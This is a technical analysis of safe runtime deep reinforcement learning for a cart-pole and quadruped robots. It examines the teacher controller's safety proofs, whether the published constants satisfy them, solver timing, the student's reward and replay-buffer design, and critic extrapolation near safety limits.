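The solver computes any Q, R and T that satisfy the inequalities, without optimizing for the gentlest or fastest controller. Its reliability matters because it runs while the plant is operating. Mao and colleagues found that the default solver in their Python toolbox was unstable and that its accuracy varied between computers, so they switched to another. Cao and colleagues found MATLAB's solver more consistent than the Python one, but used Python on the real robot because passing data between the two programs would have added delay. Real-DRL's pseudocode has no step for when the solver finds no solution.

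### Why the error stays small

Theorem 5.2 in Real-DRL states that a teacher built this way meets all three requirements. It assumes that the mismatch is bounded everywhere in the patch:

$$h(e)^\top P\, h(e) \le \kappa$$

The bound κ limits how far the mismatch can move the plant in one step, measured the same way as V. The designers choose κ in advance, and Real-DRL adds a compensating action when its estimate of the mismatch exceeds κ.

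The proof starts from the next error, (A + BF)e + h. Putting this into V gives a term for the motion that the model predicts, a term for the mismatch, and a cross term that contains both. For any vectors x and y and any positive φ,

$$2x^\top P y \le \phi\, x^\top P x + \tfrac{1}{\phi}\, y^\top P y$$

which splits the cross term between the other two. The predicted motion now carries a factor of 1 + φ and the mismatch a factor of 1 + 1/φ. The inequality for shrinking the error limits the first of these terms to αV, and κ limits the second:

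$$V(t+1) < \alpha V(t) + \left(1 + \tfrac{1}{\phi}\right)\kappa$$

So V shrinks by the factor α at each step, and the mismatch adds back at most a fixed amount. With the cart-pole's κ of 0.0008, this amount is 101 × 0.0008, or 0.081. The factor of 101 comes from choosing φ = 0.01. A larger φ would make the teacher less sensitive to mismatch, but the solver would have to find a gain that shrinks the error faster.

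If V is below 1 and α + (1 + 1/φ)κ is less than 1, the next V is also below 1. The same holds at every later step, so the plant stays in the ellipsoid. The ellipsoid lies inside the patch, which lies inside the safety set, so the first requirement is met. The action limit also holds, because the solver has already limited the force everywhere in the ellipsoid.

To show that the plant returns to the self-learning space, Mao and colleagues look at what happens as the steps add up. V cannot shrink to zero, because each step may add new mismatch, but it approaches a level no higher than

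$$\frac{(1+\phi)\,\kappa}{(1-\alpha)\,\phi}$$

This level has to be low enough to put the plant inside the self-learning space. The full ellipsoid extends at most θ times each limit from the target. A smaller ellipsoid with V ≤ r² extends at most rθ times each limit. The target itself is at most χη times the limit from the centre, so the smaller ellipsoid fits inside the self-learning space if rθ is no more than (1 − χ)η. That gives the remaining condition of the theorem:

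$$\frac{(1+\phi)\,\kappa}{(1-\alpha)\,\phi} < \frac{(1-\chi)^2\eta^2}{\theta^2}$$

For the cart-pole the left-hand side is 0.81 and the right-hand side is 0.96. In the worst case V starts just below 1, and the bound on it falls to 0.981, 0.964 and 0.948 over the next three steps. The theorem guarantees only that the plant returns to the self-learning space after some number of steps, but with these values it returns within three steps, or 60 milliseconds.

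The condition also limits how large the designers can make the patch. Increasing θ gives the teacher more room but lowers the right-hand side. With these settings, the condition fails once θ exceeds about 0.545, well before the patch reaches the edge of the safety set.

### The earlier version in the SeC-Learning Machine

Cao and colleagues' teacher has the same basic design. It sets a target of χ·s(k), with χ = 0.25 in both of their experiments, and solves matrix inequalities for a gain. A small difference is that their experiments evaluate the model at the target instead of at the measured state. The frozen model values therefore describe the plant at the target and are less accurate at the moment of takeover.

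The patch has a different shape. In Real-DRL it is a box that contains an ellipsoid, while in the SeC-Learning Machine it is an ellipsoid around the target that passes through the state at takeover:

$$\{\, s : (s-s^*)^\top \hat P\,(s-s^*) \le (1-\chi)^2\, s(k)^\top \hat P\, s(k) \,\}$$

This definition needs no inequality to put the starting state inside, because the starting state is always on the surface. The matrix P̂ has the same role as P in Real-DRL. In the SeC-Learning Machine, P without the hat is the matrix of the safety envelope.

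The patch now has to fit inside the envelope, and for this Cao and colleagues tie the two matrices together:

$$P \prec \hat P \prec \mu P, \qquad \mu > 1$$

(They write η for μ, but their η is unrelated to the size of the self-learning space.) They set μ to 1.1, so the teacher's ellipsoids have to match the envelope's proportions to within about 5% in every direction, whereas the solver in Real-DRL can choose a new shape at each takeover.

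Their Theorem 6.2 places the patch inside the envelope if

$$(1-\chi)^2\mu\varepsilon + \chi^2\varepsilon \le 0.5$$

where ε is the coordinator's threshold. Any state in the patch is the target plus some error. Its envelope value is at most twice the target's own value plus twice the value of the error. At takeover the plant's envelope value is about ε, so the target's is χ²ε and the error's is at most (1 − χ)²με. Doubling the sum and requiring the result to be no more than 1 gives the condition.

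The two versions also treat the model mismatch differently. Cao and colleagues assume that it is locally Lipschitz, which means that it cannot change abruptly from one state to a nearby one:

$$(h(e_1)-h(e_2))^\top P\,(h(e_1)-h(e_2)) \le \kappa\,(e_1-e_2)^\top P\,(e_1-e_2)$$

From this they derive the steady decrease in V that the dwell-time formula relies on, with β equal to α. To do this, they replace α in the inequality for shrinking the error with α − κμ(1 + 1/φ), so the gain must shrink the error faster to offset the mismatch. The result is stronger than Real-DRL's because the mismatch adds nothing back to V, so the plant can get arbitrarily close to the target.

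This result needs more than the stated assumption, because the proof uses the inequality h(e)ᵀP h(e) ≤ κ eᵀPe, which follows only if the mismatch is zero at the target. The leaning pole is a counterexample, since the teacher applies no force at the target, so gravity pulls the pole away and V rises from zero. A steady push on the robot would have a similar effect. The dwell-time formula relies on the same result, so it does not guarantee that the plant will get very close to the target. Real-DRL's assumption handles this case better because a constant bound allows some mismatch at the target, but it guarantees only a return to the self-learning space.

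Theorem 6.2 also does not limit the teacher's actions. The motor in Cao and colleagues' cart-pole can apply at most 30 newtons in either direction, but their inequalities allow a gain that would require more. Real-DRL includes two inequalities that enforce the action limits.

*Runtime Learning of Quadruped Robots in Wild Environments* combines features of the two versions. It has Real-DRL's box-shaped patch and action limits, but keeps the Lipschitz assumption and a fixed number of steps for each takeover. It gives a formula for the minimum number of steps, which can be as low as three with its settings, though its experiments use ten.

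### Updated and fixed models on rough ground

The argument for recomputing the teacher is that a fixed backup controller can fail when conditions change. *Runtime Learning of Quadruped Robots in Wild Environments* argues that a legged robot's behaviour depends on the ground, so a controller with a fixed model becomes unreliable when the terrain makes the robot behave very differently from the model. The paper concludes that the model, the control law and the target should all change in real time.

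The cart-pole example supports part of this argument, since the upright model underestimates the force needed at 0.7 rad by about 17%. But this error comes from the plant's own state and would occur even if the surroundings stayed the same. It is less clear how much the update helps when the surroundings change.

The quadruped's model treats the robot as a single rigid body. Its ten state entries are the height of the centre of mass, three angles (roll, pitch and yaw), three linear velocities and three angular velocities. The teacher's action consists of six accelerations, three linear and three angular, which a lower-level controller converts into motor torques. The matrices A and B are constant except for one block, a rotation matrix that uses the three measured angles to convert the body's angular velocity into changes in roll, pitch and yaw. The model has no term for friction, slope or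 loose stones.

The update accounts for the tilt when the robot steps on a stone and tilts. But if its feet slip on ice without tilting the body, A and B, which model how the robot responds to a given action, stay the same. The new gain may still differ because it also depends on the measured state through the condition on the starting point. The lost grip is part of the mismatch, which the proof covers only if it stays within κ.

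Mao and colleagues compared the two kinds of teacher in a simulator, on uneven ground scattered with random stones. One teacher updated its model from the current state, and the other used a fixed model. They report that only the teacher with the updated model could keep the robot safe, and that it did so even when the robot received sudden kicks. They published this result only as a video, without the number of runs, failure rates or measurements of how close the robot came to its limits.

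A single failure shows that a fixed model can be inadequate, but one successful run is much weaker evidence that the updated teacher guarantees safety on such ground. The video also does not show how large the average difference between the two teachers is. Mao and colleagues do not say which state they used to fix the model. If they set all three angles to zero, as Cao and colleagues do for the student's simplified model, the fixed teacher would treat roll as pitch whenever the robot had turned by 90 degrees. Turning alone could then account for some of the failures, even on flat ground. A run on flat ground with the same turns, or a fixed model that at least tracked the robot's heading, would separate this effect from that of the stones.

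## What the safety proof assumes, and whether the published settings meet it

In the slides for their NeurIPS talk, Mao and colleagues write that the teacher's design provides "a theoretical proof of soundness". Theorem 5.2 does prove that the teacher keeps the plant safe, but only if several things are true:

- The model mismatch stays within the bound κ everywhere in the patch.
- The sensors report the plant's true state.
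- The matrix inequalities have a solution at every takeover.
- The solver finds that solution before the teacher has to act.
- The coordinator catches the plant at the edge of the self-learning space, not well past it.

Mao and colleagues state the bound on the mismatch as a formal assumption. The other four assumptions are implicit in the theorem's wording or in how the proof uses s(k), the state at takeover.

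### How much mismatch the bound allows

The theorem assumes that hᵀPh stays within the bound κ. The designers choose κ in advance, but the solver computes P only at takeover, so the same physical disturbance can satisfy the bound at one takeover and violate it at the next.

In one step, the mismatch may move the plant by at most √κ times the distance from the centre of the teacher's ellipsoid to its surface, measured in the direction in which the mismatch pushes the plant. For the cart-pole, κ is 0.0008, so the limit is 2.8% of that distance.

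Gravity alone can push hᵀPh above κ. At the pole's target angle, it adds roughly 0.11 rad/s in one step. To keep that within the 2.8% limit, the ellipsoid has to extend about 3.9 rad/s from the target in the direction of the pole's velocity. If it extends only 2 rad/s, hᵀPh is about 0.003, nearly four times κ. The matrix inequalities don't guarantee that the ellipsoid extends far enough.

For quantities with a safety limit, the patch restricts the ellipsoid's size, which caps the mismatch for any P. The simulated quadruped's forward velocity may differ from the command by up to 1.5 m/s. Its patch size θ is 0.3, so the ellipsoid reaches at most 0.45 m/s from the target. Its κ is also 0.0008, so the mismatch can be at most 2.8% of 0.45, or about 0.013 m/s per step. At 30 steps a second, that is an unmodelled acceleration of 0.38 m/s², roughly the pull of gravity on a two-degree slope. This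 allowance looks very small for a robot that walks over stones and ice, although its lower-level controller may absorb some of the disturbance. For the real quadruped, with a κ of 0.01 and a tighter velocity limit, the same calculation gives 0.54 m/s².

Mao and colleagues say they set κ to these values to satisfy the assumption, but they report no measurements of the mismatch. They also concede that the assumption may not always hold in hard-to-predict conditions, such as a snow squall.

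This matters for the claim in the paper's abstract, where Mao and colleagues list "assured safety" in the face of unknown unknowns. They imitate unknown unknowns in their experiments by drawing disturbances from a Beta distribution whose shape changes at random at every step. The distribution has fixed upper and lower bounds because they know of no probabilistic method that handles unbounded disturbances such as earthquakes. Similarly, the theorem covers disturbances of unknown form only if their size has a limit that the designers know.

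### Where the plant is at takeover

The theorem uses one symbol for both the plant's state and the sensor reading, which treats them as equal. If a reading is wrong by w, the teacher's action changes by Fw and the plant's next state by BFw. An engineer could count this change as mismatch, but its size depends on the gain F, which does not exist until the takeover. Mao and colleagues list noisy readings among the unknowns that affect the real robot.

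The proof also assumes that s(k) lies exactly on the boundary of the self-learning space. On the cart-pole, the plant then starts 0.49 m from its target, just inside a patch that extends 0.5 m. If the first reading past the boundary is x metres, the starting distance is 0.7x, which exceeds 0.5 m when x is more than 0.714 m. The 0.72 m reading in the earlier takeover example is therefore too far out. If the previous reading was just inside the boundary, any cart moving faster than about 0.71 m/s will be past 0.714 m at the next reading, and the listed top speed is 3 m/s.

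The quadrupeds could overshoot further. The real robot's settings allow commanded accelerations of up to 10 m/s², enough to change its forward velocity by 0.33 m/s in one step. With η = 0.6, its buffer zone is 0.24 m/s wide. The simulated robot's limit of 25 m/s² allows a change of 0.83 m/s, against a buffer of 0.6 m/s. By these figures, a single bad command from the student could take either robot from inside the self-learning space to outside the safety set between two readings. The robots' legs may not be able to produce such accelerations, but the theorem does not assume any physical limit of this kind, so the proof cannot rely on one.

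### The printed constants

The constants must satisfy the theorem's two conditions, one on the size of the patch and one on the return to the self-learning space:

$$\eta < \theta + \chi\eta < 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{(1+\phi)\,\kappa}{(1-\alpha)\,\phi} < \frac{(1-\chi)^2\eta^2}{\theta^2}$$

Mao and colleagues state that their constants satisfy both conditions in all three experiments, but they do not show the calculation. The table gives the calculation, using the constants in the preprint, which has a slightly different title, *Teach and Learn in Reality*. Any correction to those constants in the conference version or the released code would change the table's results.

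| Setting | η | θ + χη (must exceed η) | Mismatch term | Must be below | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.808 | 0.960 | Both hold |
| Real quadruped, η = 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.767 | 1.96 | Left-hand condition fails |
| Real quadruped, η = 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.767 | 0.49 | Right-hand condition fails |
| Simulated quadruped | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.048 | 2.89 | Left-hand condition fails |

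The table has two rows for the real quadruped because the preprint gives η as 0.6 among the teacher's constants and as 0.3 in the description of the student. Neither value satisfies the theorem's conditions.

With η = 0.6, the teacher takes over when the real robot's forward velocity is off by 0.36 m/s. The target is then an error of 0.11 m/s, and the patch ends at an error of 0.29 m/s. The robot is therefore outside the patch when the teacher takes over, so the proof does not apply.

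A misprint could explain this. If the other constants are right, the simulated robot would meet both conditions with any θ between 0.51 and 0.91, and the real robot (with η = 0.6) would meet them with a θ between 0.42 and 0.48. η and θ may have been swapped, but reversing the swap would fix only the simulated robot's settings, and the preprint separately gives 0.6 as the size of that robot's self-learning space.

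If a condition fails, the proof no longer applies, but the robot may still have been safe. The inequality that makes the error shrink applies to errors of any size, so the teacher might well bring the robot back from outside the patch. For the real robot with η = 0.6, V is at least 1.96 at takeover, but the theorem requires it to be below 1. If the mismatch also stayed within its bound in this larger region, V would still fall, and the robot would stay in the safety set as long as V started below about 7.5. However, the teacher's commands could exceed their limits by 40% or more, because the inequalities restrict them only where V is below 1.

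### Whether the matrix inequalities have a solution

The theorem assumes that the solver finds suitable matrices but does not prove that they exist. No such matrices exist for any of these settings, because the printed starting condition conflicts with the patch, as already seen with the cart-pole.

Consider a safety limit cᵢ on a single measured quantity sᵢ, and let Qᵢᵢ be the corresponding diagonal entry of Q. The inequality that keeps the ellipsoid inside the patch and the one for the starting state give

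$$Q_{ii} < \theta^2 c_i^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad Q_{ii} > n\, s_i(k)^2$$

where n is the number of entries in the state. At takeover, at least one quantity has reached η times its limit, so its sᵢ(k)² is at least η²cᵢ². Both inequalities can hold only if

$$\sqrt{n}\,\eta < \theta$$

For the quadrupeds, with ten state entries and η = 0.6, this would require 1.90 to be less than 0.30. With η = 0.3 for the real robot, 0.95 would still have to be less than 0.30. Even without the factor √n, η would have to be smaller than θ, and it isn't in any of the table's four rows.

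Changing θ alone would not help, because the patch must also fit inside the safety set. Together the two requirements limit η to about 0.43 for the cart-pole and 0.3 for the quadrupeds, which would leave the student much less room.

The weaker condition that would be enough for the proof, with only the starting error e(k) = (1 − χ)s(k) inside the ellipsoid, is also a linear matrix inequality:

$$\begin{bmatrix} 1 & e(k)^\top \\ e(k) & Q \end{bmatrix} \succ 0$$

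This gives Qᵢᵢ > (1 − χ)²sᵢ(k)², and the combined requirement becomes (1 − χ)η < θ. This is equivalent to η < θ + χη, which is already a condition of the theorem. The cart-pole now meets the requirement, since (1 − χ)η is 0.49 and θ is 0.50. The quadrupeds with η = 0.6 still fail, since θ is 0.30 and (1 − χ)η is 0.42 for the real robot and 0.51 for the simulated one.

The inequality for shrinking the error creates a further problem for the cart-pole. In the teacher's model, a force on the cart changes the velocities within one step but the angle only in the next. Suppose the pole is momentarily still at 0.7 rad. Its angle error is 0.49 rad, and the model predicts the same error at the next step, whatever force the teacher applies. But the inequality requires V to fall below 0.89 in that step, and all states with V below 0.89 lie within √0.89 × 0.5 = 0.47 rad of the target, so no gain can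 satisfy the inequality. The conflict is worse if the pole is still falling outwards, as it normally would be at takeover.

Raising θ from 0.5 to 0.54 would remove this obstacle for a pole moving outwards at up to about 1.4 rad/s, and both conditions of the theorem would still hold. The change is so small that the cart-pole settings may have been rounded. Someone would have to run the solver to find out whether the full set of inequalities then has a solution, because that depends on the force limit and the cart's motion.

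The teacher must have had gains for the experiments to run. For the cart-pole and the simulated quadruped, Mao and colleagues used MATLAB's solver. It returns a number, tmin, whose sign indicates whether a solution exists, but it can return matrices even when the sign indicates that none does. Their listing calculates the gain without checking tmin. The teacher may therefore have used gains that came close to satisfying the inequalities and worked well in practice, though the theorem would not cover them. This can't explain the gains on the real quadruped, which used a Python toolbox that returns no matrices when it finds the problem infeasible. The code on that robot presumably solved different inequalities or used different constants. The preprint does not explain the discrepancy.

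### Compensating for a large mismatch

Mao and colleagues add a mechanism for disturbances that exceed κ. At each step, the teacher compares the new reading with what its model predicted from the previous one:

$$d(t) = e(t) - A\,e(t-1) - B\,a(t-1)$$

The difference d is an estimate of the mismatch over the last step. If dᵀPd is greater than κ, the teacher assumes that the mismatch will be about the same in the next step and adds an action to oppose it:

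$$a_{\text{comp}} = -\left(B^\top B + \lambda I\right)^{-1} B^\top d$$

This least-squares fit finds the action whose predicted effect comes closest to cancelling d. The small positive number λ ensures that the inverse exists. The preprint omits the minus sign, which is probably another slip, because the action would then push the plant in the same direction as the disturbance.

The mechanism can cancel only the part of a disturbance that the actuators can oppose. Suppose a gust of wind adds 0.1 rad/s to the cart-pole's pole in one step, with the pole at 0.7 rad and λ negligible. The formula gives an extra force of about 2.3 newtons. This removes 0.076 rad/s of the disturbance and leaves 0.024 rad/s, but it also adds an unwanted 0.043 m/s to the cart's velocity, because the same force acts on both the cart and the pole. The least-squares fit also weights metres per second and radians per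 second equally, while the theorem weights them through P, so a better fit does not guarantee a smaller hᵀPh.

In the quadruped's model, the six commanded accelerations can correct any error in the six velocities, but they cannot directly correct the height or the three angles. A slip on ice is harder to correct, because the matrix B is accurate only if the robot's feet can produce the acceleration the teacher commands. If the feet have no grip, a larger command may only make them slide more.

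The proof's action limits also apply only to F·e, so they don't cover the compensating action. On the real quadruped, an unexpected velocity change of 0.3 m/s in one step requires an extra 9 m/s², and the limit for the whole action is 10 m/s².

The teacher also has to observe a mismatch before it can respond, so the first step of a large disturbance goes uncorrected. With the cart-pole's constants and V close to 1, a disturbance 11% stronger than the permitted maximum is enough to push the theorem's bound on the next V above 1. Mao and colleagues say that compensation restores the assumption in a timely way, but they prove no limit on how long this takes or how far the plant moves in the meantime. Compensation is a sensible engineering measure and may account for much of the robots' resistance to kicks and dropped loads, but it does not extend the theorem to those events.

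### Solver time and the length of a step

The proof has the teacher's first action take effect from s(k), the same state that the solver needs as its input. At 30 steps a second, the solver has 33.3 ms. Besides their C solver, Mao and colleagues timed the Python toolbox on the same quadruped inequalities:

| Computer | C solver | Steps | Python toolbox | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop | 13.8 ms | 0.4 | 49.2 ms | 1.5 |
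| Small Intel PC | 33.3 ms | 1.0 | 61.8 ms | 1.9 |
| Jetson AGX Orin | 35.7 ms | 1.1 | 137.5 ms | 4.1 |
| Raspberry Pi 4 | 149.9 ms | 4.5 | 509.4 ms | 15.3 |

Only the desktop with the C solver finishes with time to spare. The small PC takes 33.26 ms, leaving less than 0.1 ms to read the sensors and send the command. The C solver also uses less memory, under 10 MB on every machine, while the Python toolbox uses more than 400 MB.

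The real quadruped's teacher ran the Python toolbox on a desktop computer. If that desktop was about as fast as the one in the table, each solve took around one and a half control steps. The preprint does not specify which action reaches the robot during that time. If the robot keeps following the student's last command, it can move well past the state for which the teacher is computing a gain. Mao and colleagues call solve times of 0.01 to 0.04 seconds negligible. The C solver's times on the three faster machines fall within that range, but none of the Python times do.

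The table also gives a single time for each combination, without the spread. A safety guarantee depends on the slowest possible solve, and an iterative solver may need more iterations for some takeover states than for others. A desktop that averages 14 ms probably has enough margin. For the Jetson, the robot's predicted state one or two steps after takeover would be a better input to the solver than its state at takeover, although the prediction error would then count towards the mismatch.

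## The student: learning from its own actions and from the teacher's

The student is the only part of the architecture that learns. For the cart-pole in Real-DRL, the student's actor is a network with hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units and about 42,000 adjustable numbers, compared with four in the teacher's gain. The student trains on steps recorded while it was in control and on steps recorded while the teacher had taken over. The SeC-Learning Machine puts both kinds in one buffer and samples it uniformly. Real-DRL stores them separately and uses the plant's current state to set how many of the teacher's steps go into each training batch.

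### A learned correction to a fixed controller

Cao and colleagues build their student on Phy-DRL (physics-regulated deep reinforcement learning), an earlier method from the same group. The student's action is a sum:

$$a_{\text{student}} = a_{\text{net}} + F s$$

The student's action is the sum of a network's output, a_net, and the output of a linear controller with gain F. The designers compute F once from a simplified model of the plant, and unlike the teacher's gain, it never changes. The sum is called a residual policy because the network only has to learn to correct the fixed controller's errors.

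For the cart-pole, the simplified model assumes that the pole is nearly upright and ignores friction. With the cart's position x and velocity v, and the pole's angle ψ and angular velocity ω, the published gain gives a force in newtons of

$$F s = 22.4\,x + 17.0\,v + 69.1\,\psi + 12.6\,\omega$$

When the cart is at rest in the centre and the pole is momentarily still at a lean of 0.13 rad, the fixed controller pushes with 9.0 newtons. So even when the network outputs zero, a crude balancing controller is still acting on the cart.

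The designers limit both parts of the sum. When they compute F, extra matrix inequalities keep the fixed controller's force within ±25 newtons everywhere in the safety envelope. The network's last layer outputs a number between −1 and 1, which a scale factor scales to between −a_max and a_max. According to Cao and colleagues, balancing the two ranges involves a trade-off, because a small range for the network makes the student easier to analyse but limits its performance, while a large range does the opposite.

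They don't report a_max for the cart-pole. Its motor can apply 30 newtons, so an a_max of 5 would keep the total within the motor's limit and give the network a sixth of the combined range.

### A reward built from the safety envelope

Let E(s) = sᵀPs be the envelope value of a state, which is 1 on the envelope's surface. For a step from s to s′, the student's reward is

$$R = s^\top H s - E(s') + w, \qquad H = (A+BF)^\top P\,(A+BF)$$

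where A and B are the matrices of the simplified model. If that model were exact and the network output zero, the next state would be (A + BF)s. So sᵀHs is the envelope value that the fixed controller should reach by itself. The difference between the first two terms is positive when the real plant ends the step with a lower envelope value than this prediction. The last term, w, covers other aims such as saving energy.

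In the example with the pole at 0.13 rad, the published matrices give an envelope value of 0.478. The model predicts that the fixed controller's 9 newtons will lower it to 0.405 in one step. If the network adds 3 newtons, the same model predicts 0.350, so the safety part of the reward is the difference, 0.055.

This reward also comes with a safety condition. The matrices P and F satisfy H ≺ αP, with α = 0.87 for the cart-pole. Write r for the safety part of the reward, so that E(s′) = sᵀHs − r. If r is at least α − 1, then

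$$E(s') \le \alpha E(s) + 1 - \alpha$$

and E(s′) cannot exceed 1 if E(s) did not. The plant therefore stays in the envelope as long as no step ends more than 0.13 above the model's prediction. Engineers can check this condition on recorded data, but training does not enforce it. The algorithm maximises a discounted sum of rewards, and a policy with a high sum can still have one step below −0.13.

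For the cart-pole, Cao and colleagues set w to −a_net². If the formula takes a_net in newtons, the penalty for the extra 3 newtons is 9, about 160 times the gain they bring in that step. If it takes the network's output before scaling, and a_max is 5, the penalty is 0.36, still several times the gain. Later steps may bring further gains, but a penalty this large favours a network that changes the fixed controller's action very little.

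*Runtime Learning Machine* replaces the prediction with the current envelope value, so the safety part is simply E(s) − E(s′). Mathematically this is convenient, because most of the terms cancel when the rewards are added up:

$$\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\big(E_t - E_{t+1}\big) = E_0 - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge 1}\gamma^{t-1}E_t$$

The right-hand side is the starting value minus a weighted average of all later values. Maximising the return therefore means keeping the plant near the centre, with the most weight on the near future.

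Real-DRL's cart-pole student also has a reward of this form, with a different matrix and a penalty of 0.015 times the squared force. Its discount factor γ is 0.9, so the next 22 steps, or 0.44 seconds, account for 90% of the weight on rewards. That seems a sensible horizon for balancing a pole.

This horizon is short for a robot that has to walk to a waypoint. The simulated quadruped in Real-DRL has the same discount factor and takes 30 steps a second, so a bonus for arriving three seconds from now counts for less than a ten-thousandth of its value. The student therefore has to rely on a smaller reward at every step for getting closer. Mao and colleagues print this reward as positive when the distance to the waypoint grows, which must be a sign error.

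### Storing the teacher's action as a correction

During a takeover, the teacher's action replaces the whole sum. The SeC-Learning Machine cannot store that action unchanged, because its critic evaluates only the network's part. It stores the difference instead:

$$a_{\text{net}} \leftarrow a_{\text{teacher}} - F s$$

Suppose the teacher pushes with 12 newtons in a state where the fixed controller would have pushed with 9. The buffer receives the difference, 3 newtons, as the network's action. If it received 12 instead, and the network learned to output 12 in that state, the student would push with 9 + 12 = 21 newtons.

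The corrected record is true in the sense that a network output of 3 would have produced the same force and the same next state, so it can be used for off-policy learning. The fixed controller is not corrected because, as Cao and colleagues explain, its model does not change and its behaviour can be analysed.

The reward also needs correcting if it depends on the network's action. For example, if the network had output −6 newtons when the teacher took over, and the penalty is −a_net² with a_net in newtons, the original reward would include a penalty of 36 for an action whose penalty should be 9. The equations in the 2024 paper correct only the action, but *Runtime Learning Machine* adds a rule that also recomputes the reward.

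What the student can learn from the difference depends on how the two controllers differ. The teacher aims for a target s\*, which in the SeC-Learning Machine is a quarter of the state at takeover, while the fixed controller aims for the centre. If both had the same gain, the stored action would be

$$F(s - s^*) - F s = -F s^*$$

which stays constant throughout the takeover and amounts to at most about 5 newtons on the cart-pole. It would contain nothing except the shift in the target. The records contain more than this only because the teacher computes a different gain from a better model.

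A larger difference can fall outside the network's range. Suppose a_max is 10 and the teacher pushes with 24 newtons where the fixed controller would push with 9. The difference is 15, but the network can add at most 10, for a total of 19 newtons. If the program stores 15, the critic learns the value of an action that the actor cannot produce. The actor may then move to the end of its range, where the last layer's output barely responds to further training. If the program cuts the 15 down to 10, the record becomes false because it pairs a 19-newton push with the result of a 24-newton one.

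Cao and colleagues give no rule for this case. Their teacher's inequalities don't limit the teacher's force either, so only the motor does. The motor limit is 30 newtons and the fixed part can reach 25, so the teacher's force and the fixed part could differ by as much as 55. An a_max of 55 would cover every case, but it would also let the network completely override the fixed controller.

Real-DRL does not need the subtraction because it stores the total action for both controllers. Its cart-pole student has no fixed part, and Mao and colleagues describe quadruped students with and without one. Storing totals keeps every record accurate, but a student with a fixed part and a limited network may still be unable to reproduce what the teacher did.

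### Two buffers

Mao and colleagues store the teacher's steps in a separate buffer to deal with an imbalance in the data. Accidents tend to happen in rare situations near the limits, so an ordinary buffer contains few records of them, and random sampling seldom picks those records. If the teacher is in control for 2% of the steps, a uniform batch of 512 contains about ten of its actions.

On the cart-pole, each buffer holds 100,000 steps. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, so neither buffer can overflow in a run of 100 episodes, and data from the earliest takeovers remains available until the end.

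The number of steps that a batch takes from the teacher's buffer is

$$L_{\text{teacher}} = \min\{\,L,\ \lceil L\,(\rho_1 V(s) + \rho_2)\rceil\,\}$$

and the rest come from the student's buffer. L is the batch size, which is 512 in all three experiments. V(s) = sᵀPs is the safety indicator, calculated from the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the safety set. It measures how far the plant is from the centre, whereas the V in the teacher's proof measures the distance from the teacher's target. The constant ρ₂ sets a minimum share for the teacher, and ρ₁ controls how quickly the share rises as the plant moves outwards.

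Mao and colleagues report these constants for two of their three experiments. On the cart-pole, ρ₁ is 10 and ρ₂ is 0.1. On the simulated quadruped, ρ₁ is 0.01 and ρ₂ is 0.05.

| V(s) | Teacher's steps, cart-pole | Teacher's steps, simulated quadruped |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52 | 26 |
| 0.01 | 103 | 26 |
| 0.05 | 308 | 26 |
| 0.09 | 512 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 512 | 29 |
| 1 | 512 | 31 |

With the cart-pole's settings, the whole batch comes from the teacher's data once V reaches 0.09. With the quadruped's settings, the teacher's share rises only from 5% at the centre of the ellipsoid to 6% at its surface, so the sampling is close to a fixed 5% share. Mao and colleagues explain the method with a different example, in which the entire batch comes from the teacher's buffer at V = 1.

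To see where 0.09 lies on the cart-pole, V needs a definite formula. As noted earlier, a largest ellipsoid exists only if the velocity ranges listed for the simulator count as limits. The formula is then

$$V(s) = x^2 + \psi^2 + \left(\tfrac{v}{3}\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac{\omega}{4.5}\right)^2$$

V then reaches 0.09 when the cart is at rest 0.3 m from the centre with the pole upright and still, or when the centred cart moves at 0.9 m/s. The student stays in control up to 0.7 m from the centre and a pole angle of 0.7 rad. Even when both velocities are zero, its own experience contributes to the batch for only about 14% of the position and angle combinations in the self-learning space.

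Without velocity limits, V approaches x² + ψ², and it would be close to 0 instead of 0.79 for a pole that swings through the upright position at 4 rad/s. The printed set for the simulated quadruped has the same problem, since it bounds only four of the ten state entries. The set for the real robot bounds only two. Mao and colleagues list no ranges for the other entries, although they do for the cart-pole. Their code must have limited these entries in some way or used another matrix.

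The current state determines how many of the teacher's steps are in the batch, but not which ones. A batch drawn while the pole leans left may contain takeovers from the right-hand end of the track. On the cart-pole, the method therefore works more like a schedule. Early in training, the plant is often far from the centre, and most batches consist of takeovers. As the student improves, the plant spends more time near the centre and the batches contain more of the student's steps. This fits Mao and colleagues' intention that the student learn safety before performance.

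The formula is hard to apply at the start of training because it requires at least 52 steps from the teacher's buffer, which is empty until the first takeover. After the teacher's first action the buffer holds a single record, and V is above 0.49 while the plant is outside the self-learning space, so the next batch would be 512 copies of that record. Programs commonly wait until a buffer holds some records before sampling from it, but the pseudocode contains no such rule.

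### Actions that nobody tries in the buffer zone

The main weakness of both designs comes from how they keep the plant safe. Near the limits only the teacher acts, so every record from the buffer zone contains a teacher action. The critic must still value the student's actions there, because its training target includes the value of the action the student would choose in the next state. If that state is in the buffer zone, the records don't show the result of that action, so the critic has to extrapolate from other states and actions. Mao and colleagues do not discuss this, but it follows from the design.

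Suppose, with invented numbers, the cart is at 0.8 m and moving outwards, and the teacher has always pushed it back with about 30 newtons. The critic has learned that this action has a return of −0.2. It has no data on an outward push of 20 newtons, and its estimate for that push happens to be 0.5. Training moves the actor towards actions with higher estimates, so the student's policy at 0.8 m shifts towards pushing the cart off the end of the track.

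In ordinary reinforcement learning, such a mistake tends to be corrected because the student tries the overrated action, the result is bad, and the critic lowers its estimate. In the buffer zone, the teacher takes over before the student can try the action, so the wrong estimate can persist.

The plant remains safe as long as the teacher is present and working. The student's learning may still suffer, because the same network weights produce its actions at 0.8 m, where the teacher has control, and at 0.65 m, where the student has control. The error also becomes dangerous if engineers switch the teacher off, as Mao and colleagues do in some tests to show that the student has become safe by itself.

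The way Real-DRL stores steps makes the problem harder to avoid. The pseudocode drops the student's step across the boundary of the self-learning space. If the code does the same, all of the student's records begin and end inside that space and all of the teacher's begin outside it, so no record leads from inside to outside. The critic is then never trained on an action that caused a takeover, and its estimates of how bad such actions are have to be extrapolated. If the code does store these steps, as the main text implies, their immediate rewards improve those estimates. But the rest of each training target is the value of the student's next action in the buffer zone, which is again an extrapolation.

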